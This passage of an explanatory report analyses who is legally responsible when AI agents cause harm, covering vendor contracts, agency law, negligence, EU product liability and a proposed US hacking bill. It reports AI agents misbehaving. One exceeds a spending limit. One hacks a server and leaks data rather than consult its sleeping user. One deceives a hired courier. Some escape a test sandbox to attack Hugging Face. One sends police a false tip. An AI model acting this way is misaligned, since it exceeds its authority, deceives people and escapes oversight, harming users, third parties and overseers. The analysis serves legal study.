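The customer usually has a separate contract with each company, and several of these contracts may assign her the same loss. For example, Scoro, which makes business software, hosts agents that clients build inside its software and also lets clients connect outside agents to it. Scoro's *AI Policy* makes the client solely responsible in both cases, although Scoro keeps the power to block either kind of agent.

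Vercel's *Updates to legal terms June 2026* (2026) reaches a similar result by counting third-party tools as authorized users in its marketplace, so their actions bind the customer. Docker's agreement goes further and disclaims liability for an agent's actions even if they were foreseeable, according to PromptArmor's *How vendors deflect liability for AI risk*. A host may also pass on the model provider's conditions. DataRobot's *AI Policy* (2026) applies other companies' terms, including Anthropic's, to DataRobot's customers as though they had bought from those companies directly.

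Banks have recently added terms about customers' own AI agents. Realtid's *Bankerna* reports that from November 24, 2026, Wells Fargo treats an agent's instructions as if the customer had initiated and approved them, even when the agent exceeds its authority. A customer who withdraws the agent's permission must keep proof and remains responsible until the bank has been notified. Citi's customers bear the loss even if their AI tool leaks their login details, though these terms don't apply to Citi's own agents.

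Wells Fargo explains that customers can grant and withdraw permission outside its systems, where it can't always see them do so. That is a good reason to ask for notice. Between the bank and the user, it is also reasonable that the bank doesn't pay when an agent exceeds a $200 limit the bank never saw. But the user's contract with the agent provider may also leave her with the $60 loss, in which case neither company she pays has agreed to cover it.

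The outside platform often has no contract with the agent provider. Balogun Harold's *Agentic Commerce* (2026) points out that a shop in that position can't demand an indemnity from the company whose agent visits its site. The shop can still impose terms on its own customer, as Amazon does.

### When the contract and the product don't match

Farrag and Saber ask whether providers' contracts agree with their product documentation about who checks an agent's work. Their preprint (version 2, September 2026) hasn't been peer reviewed. It uses 121 archived items, 107 of them distinct, on GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. The archive includes 18 policy documents from seven providers.

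The study follows a code change through nine events: assigning the task, approving a plan, writing the change, opening a pull request, running checks, reviewing, approving, merging and deploying. It records up to five dimensions of each:

- authority, meaning who may act
- execution, meaning who acted and under which identity
- verification, meaning who has to check and whether the system compels it
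- consequence, meaning whom the provider's terms make responsible
- record, meaning what shows that the event happened

The product documentation describes these nine events in detail, but the contracts cover "output" in general. Five of the events don't appear in any of the 18 policy documents. Words for the other four appear only in unrelated senses, such as the "assignment" of a contract to another company. These documents therefore contain no clause about who is responsible for a merge.

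A second coder, who didn't see the first coder's labels, classified the approval controls by whether they compel a check and who performs it. The two agreed on 23 of 25 decisions. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.81 for whether a check is compelled and 0.75 for who performs it. With so few decisions, the 95% confidence intervals have lower bounds of 0.44 and 0.28. Both disagreements concerned one GitHub rule that the second coder couldn't find in the archive because the download had failed. This test didn't cover the study's two main cases, which rely on one author's reading.

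Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating any suggestion and bearing the risks of using it. But the Cursor product described earlier can approve pull requests below a set risk threshold, and when it does, it performs that evaluation itself.

Farrag and Saber accept that this may not be a legal contradiction, since a person can stay responsible for a job she delegates, even to the company that gave it to her. They object that the recorded approval looks the same whether she or Cursor's software judged the change. GitHub's audit log can mark an action as an agent's, but no page in the archive shows that it would do so for an approval Cursor's software made under her login. If the release fails, Cursor could rely on her duty to evaluate the code even though the only recorded approval came from Cursor's own product.

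Cursor's documentation sensibly warns that the product doesn't replace a full code review, but a team that fully reviewed every change would have little use for automatic approvals. GitHub announced a similar option for Copilot's code review on September 1, 2026, and leaves it off by default.

GitHub's documentation describes an agent that writes changes and opens pull requests. Its terms for individual users require them to review, test and validate output, but the section on AI doesn't mention agents. The closest provision is a rule about machine accounts, which makes the owner ultimately responsible for what the machine does.

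The terms for enterprise customers mention only agents that the customer builds or installs from templates. Farrag and Saber searched three of GitHub's enterprise documents and found no express duty to check output. Individual developers therefore have an explicit duty that those documents don't place on a company running hundreds of agents. Anthropic includes such a duty in both its consumer and business terms, so business contracts don't always omit it. However, Farrag and Saber didn't retrieve the Microsoft terms that GitHub's agreement refers to, and the general law may impose a duty anyway.

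The study's claims that something is missing need particular caution. It made eight such claims about the product documentation, and later readings refuted five of them with pages already in the archive. For example, the first version missed Claude Code's rule against merging a pull request that no human has approved. The study also draws the broader conclusion that no page describes a record showing that the user did the check her contract requires. A second reader reread the vendors' pages and confirmed this, but one overlooked page could still overturn it.

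Peralta and colleagues, cited by Farrag and Saber, inspected 717 agent-written pull requests by hand. Of those merged, 15.4% showed explicit reviewer involvement and 5.5% showed no visible interaction. Some developers may have read the code without leaving a trace, so these figures don't show how often people skipped the check.

### Should the user be responsible?

There is a reasonable case for making the user responsible, as the contracts usually do. The user chooses the task and knows what depends on it. The agent provider can't know that the printer has to work with her laptop unless she mentions it, or whether a customer will use a cheap subscription to draft a birthday message or run a payroll. If the provider had to cover every resulting loss, it would probably raise its prices, and careful customers would pay for careless ones. Being responsible also gives the user a reason to check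 the agent's work.

But a reason to check the agent's work is useful only if the user can spot the errors. In the experiments described earlier, people missed many of an agent's errors even when they were looking for them, and a contract doesn't make errors easier to find. The user can't repair the agent either. If an error costs 100,000 users $60 each, they lose $6 million in total, but hardly anyone will start a dispute over $60. The provider therefore has much less reason to fix the error than if it had to pay the whole sum. Anthropic's business terms also prevent customers from joining a class action, the usual way to combine small claims.

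The user has little choice about the terms. LegalVision's *AI Service Agreements*, a guide for Australian businesses, says that most AI providers offer standard terms that customers can't negotiate. The user can choose another provider, but the new contract is likely to be similar.

The case for holding the user responsible is convincing when she approved a $260 total that was clearly shown on the screen, because she had the relevant information. It is also convincing when she asked for "a decent printer" and got one she dislikes, because only she could have told the agent what she wanted. It is much weaker when the agent ignored her $200 limit while she was at lunch, because only the companies could have prevented that loss.

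Cursor's automatic approval falls between these cases. A team that sets a high risk threshold should accept some of the consequences. But if the software scores a dangerous change as low risk, the error is Cursor's, and a general duty to evaluate suggestions is a poor reason to hold the user responsible for it.

In a workplace, the customer bound by the business terms is the employer, not the developer who reviews the code. The employer decided how many agents to run and how many reviewers to hire, so as between the employer and the provider, it is often fair to hold the employer responsible. If the employer passed that responsibility on to a rushed reviewer, she would become a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for failures she had little power to prevent.

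A large employer may be able to negotiate better terms. Mayer Brown's *Contracting Opportunities And Challenges For Emerging Agentic AI Companies* (2026) suggests attaching a schedule to the contract that lists what the agent may do, which systems it can access and where a person must approve an action. The law firm is advising agent providers, who don't want to be liable for everything their agents might do, but the schedule could also help the customer. If it set a $200 limit for each printer and made the provider responsible for enforcing it, an order for a $260 printer would put the provider in breach of contract.

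According to Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI*, suppliers often adapt ordinary software contracts and usually won't guarantee what an agent does. They may instead promise to follow "good industry practice", which could include testing the agent before release and logging incidents. A supplier could keep that promise even if the agent makes a mistake, such as buying the wrong printer.

The woman shopping at home can't negotiate a schedule, so she would have to rely on legal limits on consumer contracts, such as the UK's rules on unfair terms.

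## Who answers in law when the agent causes harm?

The providers' terms bind only those who accepted them. When an agent harms someone else, or a court refuses to enforce a term, the general law determines who pays.

The agent can't answer in law because it has no legal standing and no money. A legislature could make agents a new kind of legal person, as legislatures did for companies, but a company has assets and directors. Giving legal personality to an agent with no money would mainly benefit the business behind it, which could direct injured people's claims to an agent that can't pay them. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers holding agents themselves criminally responsible and rejects the idea as impractical.

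The person harmed (the claimant) therefore needs a ground for holding a person or a company responsible.

| Ground | Whom it mainly reaches | What the claimant must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The user or deployer for whom the agent acted | That she allowed the act, or led the other side to believe she had |
| Failure to take care | Anyone whose carelessness contributed | A duty of care, a lack of reasonable care, and a resulting loss of a kind the law covers |
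| Defective product | The agent provider, and sometimes the model provider | A defect, and damage that it caused |
| Statutory duty | Whoever the statute names | A breach and, for compensation, a right to sue over it |

### Authority

When a human assistant buys something for an employer, agency law determines whether the purchase binds the employer. According to a commentary on Mondaq, US courts are likely to apply the same categories to AI agents. Actual authority covers what the user told the agent it could do, directly or by implication. Apparent authority covers what the seller could reasonably believe the user had allowed, based on the user's own conduct. The user can also ratify an unauthorized purchase by knowingly accepting its benefits.

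The order for the $260 printer exceeded the actual authority the user gave the agent. But she had linked her account and card to the agent, so a shop that never saw the $200 limit has a good argument that the agent had apparent authority. That argument fails if the order came with a signed mandate stating the limit. If she keeps the printer after seeing the price, she has probably ratified the purchase, so she should object quickly.

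Agency law applies to AI agents only by analogy. Dickinson Wright points out that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US case law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. An instrument can't be held liable for any of the loss. A human assistant who ignored a $200 limit might owe her employer the extra $60, and if the purchase didn't bind the employer, the shop could claim against the assistant. With an AI agent, nobody has the assistant's liability unless the law assigns it to the agent provider.

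Dickinson Wright's summary of the courts' attitude, "if you use the tool, you own what the tool does," is too broad outside contract law. For example, a driver whose brakes fail without warning usually isn't liable for the crash unless she neglected the brakes.

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The drafters finished their work in 1999 and had in mind programs that follow preset instructions. In their official comments, they also anticipated software that could act autonomously, and they left courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent".

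The act also lets an individual escape a transaction if she made an error while dealing with another party's automated system and the system gave her no chance to correct it. She must report the error promptly, deal properly with the goods and not have benefited from them. This rule helps a woman who types 11 instead of 1 when ordering printers, but it fits poorly when her own software made the error.

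When two programs deal with each other, a court may also have to decide whose knowledge counts. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case, a fault caused a trading program to make cryptocurrency trades at 250 times the market rate. According to The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, the court looked at what the programmer had intended. This worked because the program always followed his instructions. An AI agent's programmer has no comparable intention about a particular purchase, and the user's intention may be no more detailed than "buy a printer."

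Agency law can also apply to a company that supplies AI. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claims that Workday's screening software, which many employers use, discriminated against him. In July 2024, a federal court in California let part of his case proceed on the theory that the company itself, rather than its software, acted as the employers' agent, because they had given Workday some of the work of rejecting applicants.

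That ruling came on a motion to dismiss, when a judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true, so it didn't decide whether the software discriminated. Neither did a May 2025 order that provisionally let older applicants join the case as a group. The theory also rests on discrimination statutes that define "employer" to include an employer's agents, so it would be hard to use against the maker of a shopping agent.

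### Failure to take care

Any party in the chain can be liable for negligence, including a user who gave her agent far more access than it needed. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* is the best-known negligence case involving AI, although lawyers often discuss it under agency law.

In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could pay the full price and claim the discount within 90 days. He took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia, where the airline denied responsibility for the chatbot's answer. The tribunal took the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission."

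In February 2024, the tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It awarded about C$650 in damages. Unlike the Workday rulings, this one decided the claim, but it came from a small claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. The case is strong evidence that a company can't disclaim responsibility for its chatbot. It is weaker evidence about an agent that acts on other people's systems, because this chatbot only gave information on the airline's own website.

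What counts as reasonable care? US judges sometimes compare the burden of a precaution, $B$, with the probability of harm without it, $P$, multiplied by the size of the loss, $L$. Leaving out the precaution is careless if

$$B < P \times L$$

In a hypothetical case, an agent overspends on one order in 200, by $60 on average, so the expected loss is 30 cents an order. Checking each total against the user's limit would cost the host's maker a tiny fraction of a cent, so the maker would be careless to omit the check.

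The calculation assumes that somebody could have known about the risk. According to The Business Times, a defendant need only have foreseen the general kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. A bank that uses a trading agent can foresee losing money without foreseeing the particular fault. It is less clear that the provider of a personal assistant should foresee a cyberattack.

Since January 1, 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm." The statute, AB 316, applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the system.

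An agent provider in California can no longer defend itself by saying that the agent decided to break in. But the claimant still has to prove her case, and the defendant can still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm, that something else caused it or that somebody else was at fault. A jury may therefore hear much the same excuse, that no reasonable company would have expected the agent to break in.

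Reasonable care also can't always require a person to watch the agent. At a Senate hearing on September 30, Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warned that agents often work too fast and in too much volume for detailed human supervision. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that companies rely on other AI systems to monitor agents. A court would do better to ask whether the company restricted what the agent could reach, since that precaution works even when nobody is watching.

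A negligence claim over the printer faces another limit. Courts in the US and many other countries are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss, where nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged, especially when a contract already governs the relationship. Moffatt recovered damages because false information is an established exception, but the user's extra $60 may not fall within it.

### A defective product

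Product liability applies more directly to the agent provider, because the claim concerns the product's design or warnings. Mondaq's commentary suggests that a US claimant could call an agent defective if it had inadequate safeguards or didn't require human approval for high-stakes actions. Courts would probably ask whether a safer design was feasible, as it clearly was for the printer.

US law hasn't settled whether software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a 2025 case about an AI chatbot, a federal court in Florida issued an early ruling that allowed product liability claims to move forward. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office, describes the AI LEAD Act, a bill that would classify AI systems as products.

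The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI systems. Member states must write it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after that date. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

The directive also helps a claimant who can't look inside an AI system. If she presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, and she shows that a defect or its causal role is likely, the court must presume it, though the manufacturer can rebut this. A provider can't exclude this liability in its terms of service. If the fault lies in the underlying model, the model provider may be liable too,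 as the maker of a component.

But the directive covers only some kinds of harm:

| Harm to the user | Covered? |
|---|---|
| An agent controlling her heating causes a fire that injures her | Yes |
| An agent permanently deletes her family photographs | Yes |
| An agent deletes files she uses for work | No |
| An agent leaks her private messages | Not by itself |
| An agent spends $260 instead of $200 | No |

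Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company whose database an agent deletes needs another legal basis. Agents today mostly spend money, send messages and change business data, most of which the directive does not cover.

Making a company pay regardless of fault still seems to give it a reason to test its agent, because a company that tests thoroughly should have fewer accidents to pay for. In the invented example above, a provider that had to repay every overspend would save about 30 cents an order by preventing overspends. The Business Times objects that the rule creates a moral hazard, because a company that tested its agent thoroughly has the same exposure as one that didn't. This seems mistaken, because the two companies would pay the same amount for each accident, but the one that tested should pay less in total.

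A better objection is that the provider would also pay for harm it couldn't have prevented at a reasonable cost, and would pass the expense on to every customer. The directive limits this by requiring a defect. It also lets a manufacturer avoid liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, although member states can restrict that defence.

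### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives companies duties that apply before anything goes wrong. It distinguishes providers, which develop an AI system and market it under their own name, from deployers, which use the system in their work. An employer that gives its staff a purchasing agent is a deployer, but a woman who uses one to buy a printer for her home is not, because the definition excludes personal use.

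The EU AI Act's main duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

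That division is sensible because each company gets the duties it is able to perform. For example, only the provider can build a stop button, and only the employer can assign someone to use it. The two articles also cover most of what a person needs to oversee an agent properly. Article 26 doesn't mention time, but the "support" it requires should include enough of it. If an employer gives a recruiter one afternoon to check an agent's ranking of 500 applicants, she could argue that she wasn't given the necessary support.

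She will have to wait, however. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has delayed them to December 2, 2027 for uses on the Act's list and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

Many agents will remain outside these rules even then, because the classification depends mainly on what a system is for. The list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring, education, border control and parts of law enforcement, but not shopping, booking travel or writing ordinary software. Being able to act without supervision doesn't make an agent high-risk. Even in a listed area, a system that performs only a narrow procedural task can be exempt, unless it profiles people.

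A general-purpose agent can become high-risk because of how a customer uses it. If an employer uses an agent sold for office errands to rank job applicants, the employer may legally become the provider and take on the provider's duties, including the design duties in Article 14. The employer would struggle to perform them because it can't redesign the model.

A breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but the EU AI Act gives an injured person no right to damages. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The Act can still help a claimant indirectly, because under the Product Liability Directive a court presumes that a product is defective if it does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered.

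### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The US has no federal statute on liability for AI agents. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced one on October 1, 2026, after a series of intrusions by AI companies' own agents. It deals only with hacking. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the AI Agent Accountability Act would do three things:

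- apply parts of the CFAA, the federal law against hacking, to operators that knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss
- make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and didn't put reasonable safeguards in place
- let the federal and state attorneys general sue to block operators and developers that commit, attempt or conspire to commit hacking offences

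The CFAA generally requires intentional access to a computer, and a company whose agent broke into a server can argue that it intended no such access. The bill would focus instead on what the company knew when it built or ran the agent. Developers of the most capable models would struggle to deny knowing that their agents can hack, so most cases against them would probably depend on whether their safeguards were reasonable.

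The operator's standard is harder to interpret. MeriTalk's summary describes the agent as "recklessly" causing the damage, but recklessness means ignoring a risk one is aware of, and it is unclear how a court would find that in software. Hawley described the standard differently in a newspaper article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, where he wrote that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way." That version is easier to apply and fairer to users because it depends on their own conduct.

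The bill isn't law. On November 9, Dickinson Wright was still writing about what would happen "if it passes." *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the bill as introduced, while Dickinson Wright says only that the senators announced it. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, it will lapse.

They would do so in a Congress changed by the November elections, in which Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. But AP, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), expects AI legislation to be hard to pass, partly because President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

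### Who authorised, who could prevent, who can pay

Who is liable depends on the legal ground. Under agency law, liability depends on who authorised the act, and in negligence, on who could reasonably have prevented it. A claimant also cares about who has the money.

| Case | Who authorised it? | Who could have prevented it? | Who can compensate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays $260 under a $200 limit | The user, but only up to $200 | The host's maker and the agent provider | The shop, by taking the printer back, or either of those companies |
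| The agent breaks into a server to book a class | The user authorised only the booking | The agent provider, and perhaps the server's owner | The agent provider |
| The agent hires a man who doesn't know the purpose | The user authorised only the lawful task | The agent provider, and perhaps the hiring site | The agent provider, or the user for a small loss |
| A developer's agents break out of a test | The developer authorised only the test | The developer | The developer |

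### The $260 printer

The shop will probably win against the user if it never saw her limit, because she appeared to have authorised the order. She would then have to recover the extra $60 from a company that could have prevented the overspend. Negligence law may not cover a purely financial loss, the EU directive doesn't cover it, and the provider's terms make her accept the risk. Although the shop has the best defence, it is the only party likely to give her money back, through its returns policy. In the EU, she could usually return an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason.

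Agency law treats her reasonably in a dispute with the shop, which did nothing wrong. But ending the analysis there would be unfair to her, because the host's maker had both numbers and could have stopped the order.

### The agent that broke into a server

In May 2026, a working group convened by Singapore's IMDA published a discussion paper that includes the following case, as recounted by The Business Times. A user tells her personal assistant agent to sign her up for a class at midnight. The agent needs her data, but the server that holds it is down for maintenance. The agent hacks the server, gets the data and leaks other people's personal information. Its recorded reasoning shows that it would normally have checked with her, but decided that she was asleep and the class might fill up.

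The user authorised a booking, and no reasonable reading of her request includes a break-in. If the agent accessed the server from her computer, she might count as the person who entered it under the reasoning in the Perplexity case. But she didn't intend to enter it, so she would have a good defence to a hacking charge. She was also asleep at the time and had no practical way to prevent it.

The agent provider had a better chance than the user of preventing the harm. The agent's reasoning first concluded that it should ask, then justified not asking, which means the provider had left that decision to the model. Code that blocked the agent from systems it had no permission to use would have worked even while the user slept. A claimant could argue that the lack of such a block was careless or a design defect.

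The provider would reply that it couldn't have foreseen a cyberattack from a booking assistant. The Business Times accepts that nobody could have predicted it, which was fair when the paper came out in May. That position is much weaker now that agents are known to have hacked around obstacles to finish a task. A company that releases a similar agent in 2027 will find it hard to persuade a judge that it didn't know about the problem.

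The people whose information leaked have no contract with the user or her agent's provider, and may not know that either exists. They can identify only the company that owned the server, which was itself a victim. In the EU, they could claim compensation from that company under data protection law if its security was inadequate. The company could then pursue the agent's provider if the server's logs showed whose agent it was.

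### The man who collected a printer

Krook's paper is about agents that hire people through online labour sites. In February 2026, an agent posted a job on one such site, RentAHuman, for somebody to meet its user at a door in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. An agent could divide a crime into errands that each look as innocent as this one.

Suppose the user tells her agent to get her a printer as cheaply as possible. The agent hires a man to collect one from an office and falsely tells him that she has already paid for it. He picks it up, delivers it and earns $20.

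A person who takes someone else's property isn't guilty of theft if he honestly believes he is allowed to. Under the innocent agent principle, someone who uses an unknowing person to commit a crime counts as having committed it herself. The principle requires the person behind the act to have a guilty mind, so it doesn't apply when an AI agent takes property for a user who only wanted a bargain. The software can't form a criminal intention either. If the user had planned the theft, the principle would apply to her without any new law.

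Krook proposes to close the gap by making users and hired workers strictly liable (without proof of intent or carelessness) for commonly known risks, and by making it an offence to knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards. Developers would be strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks. The rule for workers seems harsh, because a courier can't investigate every parcel and is the person the agent deceived. The agent provider, or a hiring site that lets agents post jobs, is better able to prevent the deception, for example by requiring a named person to vouch for each job.

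The civil claim is simpler. The office can demand the printer back from the user, and if she keeps it after learning the truth, she is no longer innocent. But in many legal systems, taking somebody else's property is a civil wrong even when done by honest mistake. The office might therefore also sue the man, the only person on its security camera, for the printer's value, although he didn't authorise the plan, couldn't have seen through it and probably has the least money of anyone involved.

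### Agents under test

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that AI agents had hacked into part of its systems. Five days later, OpenAI identified the agents as its own (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). They had escaped a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. About 700 of more than 1,200 agents took part in the attack.

Morally, this is the easiest of the four cases. No user had asked for anything. OpenAI built the agents, ran them and chose the tests, so it filled nearly every role. It could have isolated the agents better, and it has the money to pay for the damage. Hugging Face's systems had weaknesses that the agents exploited, but the company had not agreed to let them in.

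The criminal law is less straightforward, because OpenAI authorised a test, not an attack. Dickinson Wright notes that hacking laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct, and Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that existing law may offer no clear-cut answer. The developer provision of the Hawley–Murphy bill fits this case much better than the case of the woman with the printer. Negligence is a more promising basis for liability than the current hacking laws, since a company that tests agents capable of hacking should foresee that they might escape the test.

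Plaintiffs have taken other approaches in two lawsuits against OpenAI, neither of them brought by Hugging Face, the company with the most obvious loss. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, is suing under California's computer crime and unfair competition laws. OpenAI has responded by pointing to its published technical report, its decision to slow development and a model it held back. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants a court to bar new models that lack safeguards approved by a third party.

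*October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents and safeguards. The commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving that a company meant to hack anyone. An order to improve safeguards would help prevent further intrusions, but it wouldn't necessarily compensate anyone already harmed.

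These agents can also cause harm without hacking. Lau and colleagues also report that one of Anthropic's agents sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The senators' bill wouldn't cover that, because anybody may submit a tip. The police would have to argue that Anthropic was careless and put a dollar value on the hours their detectives lost.
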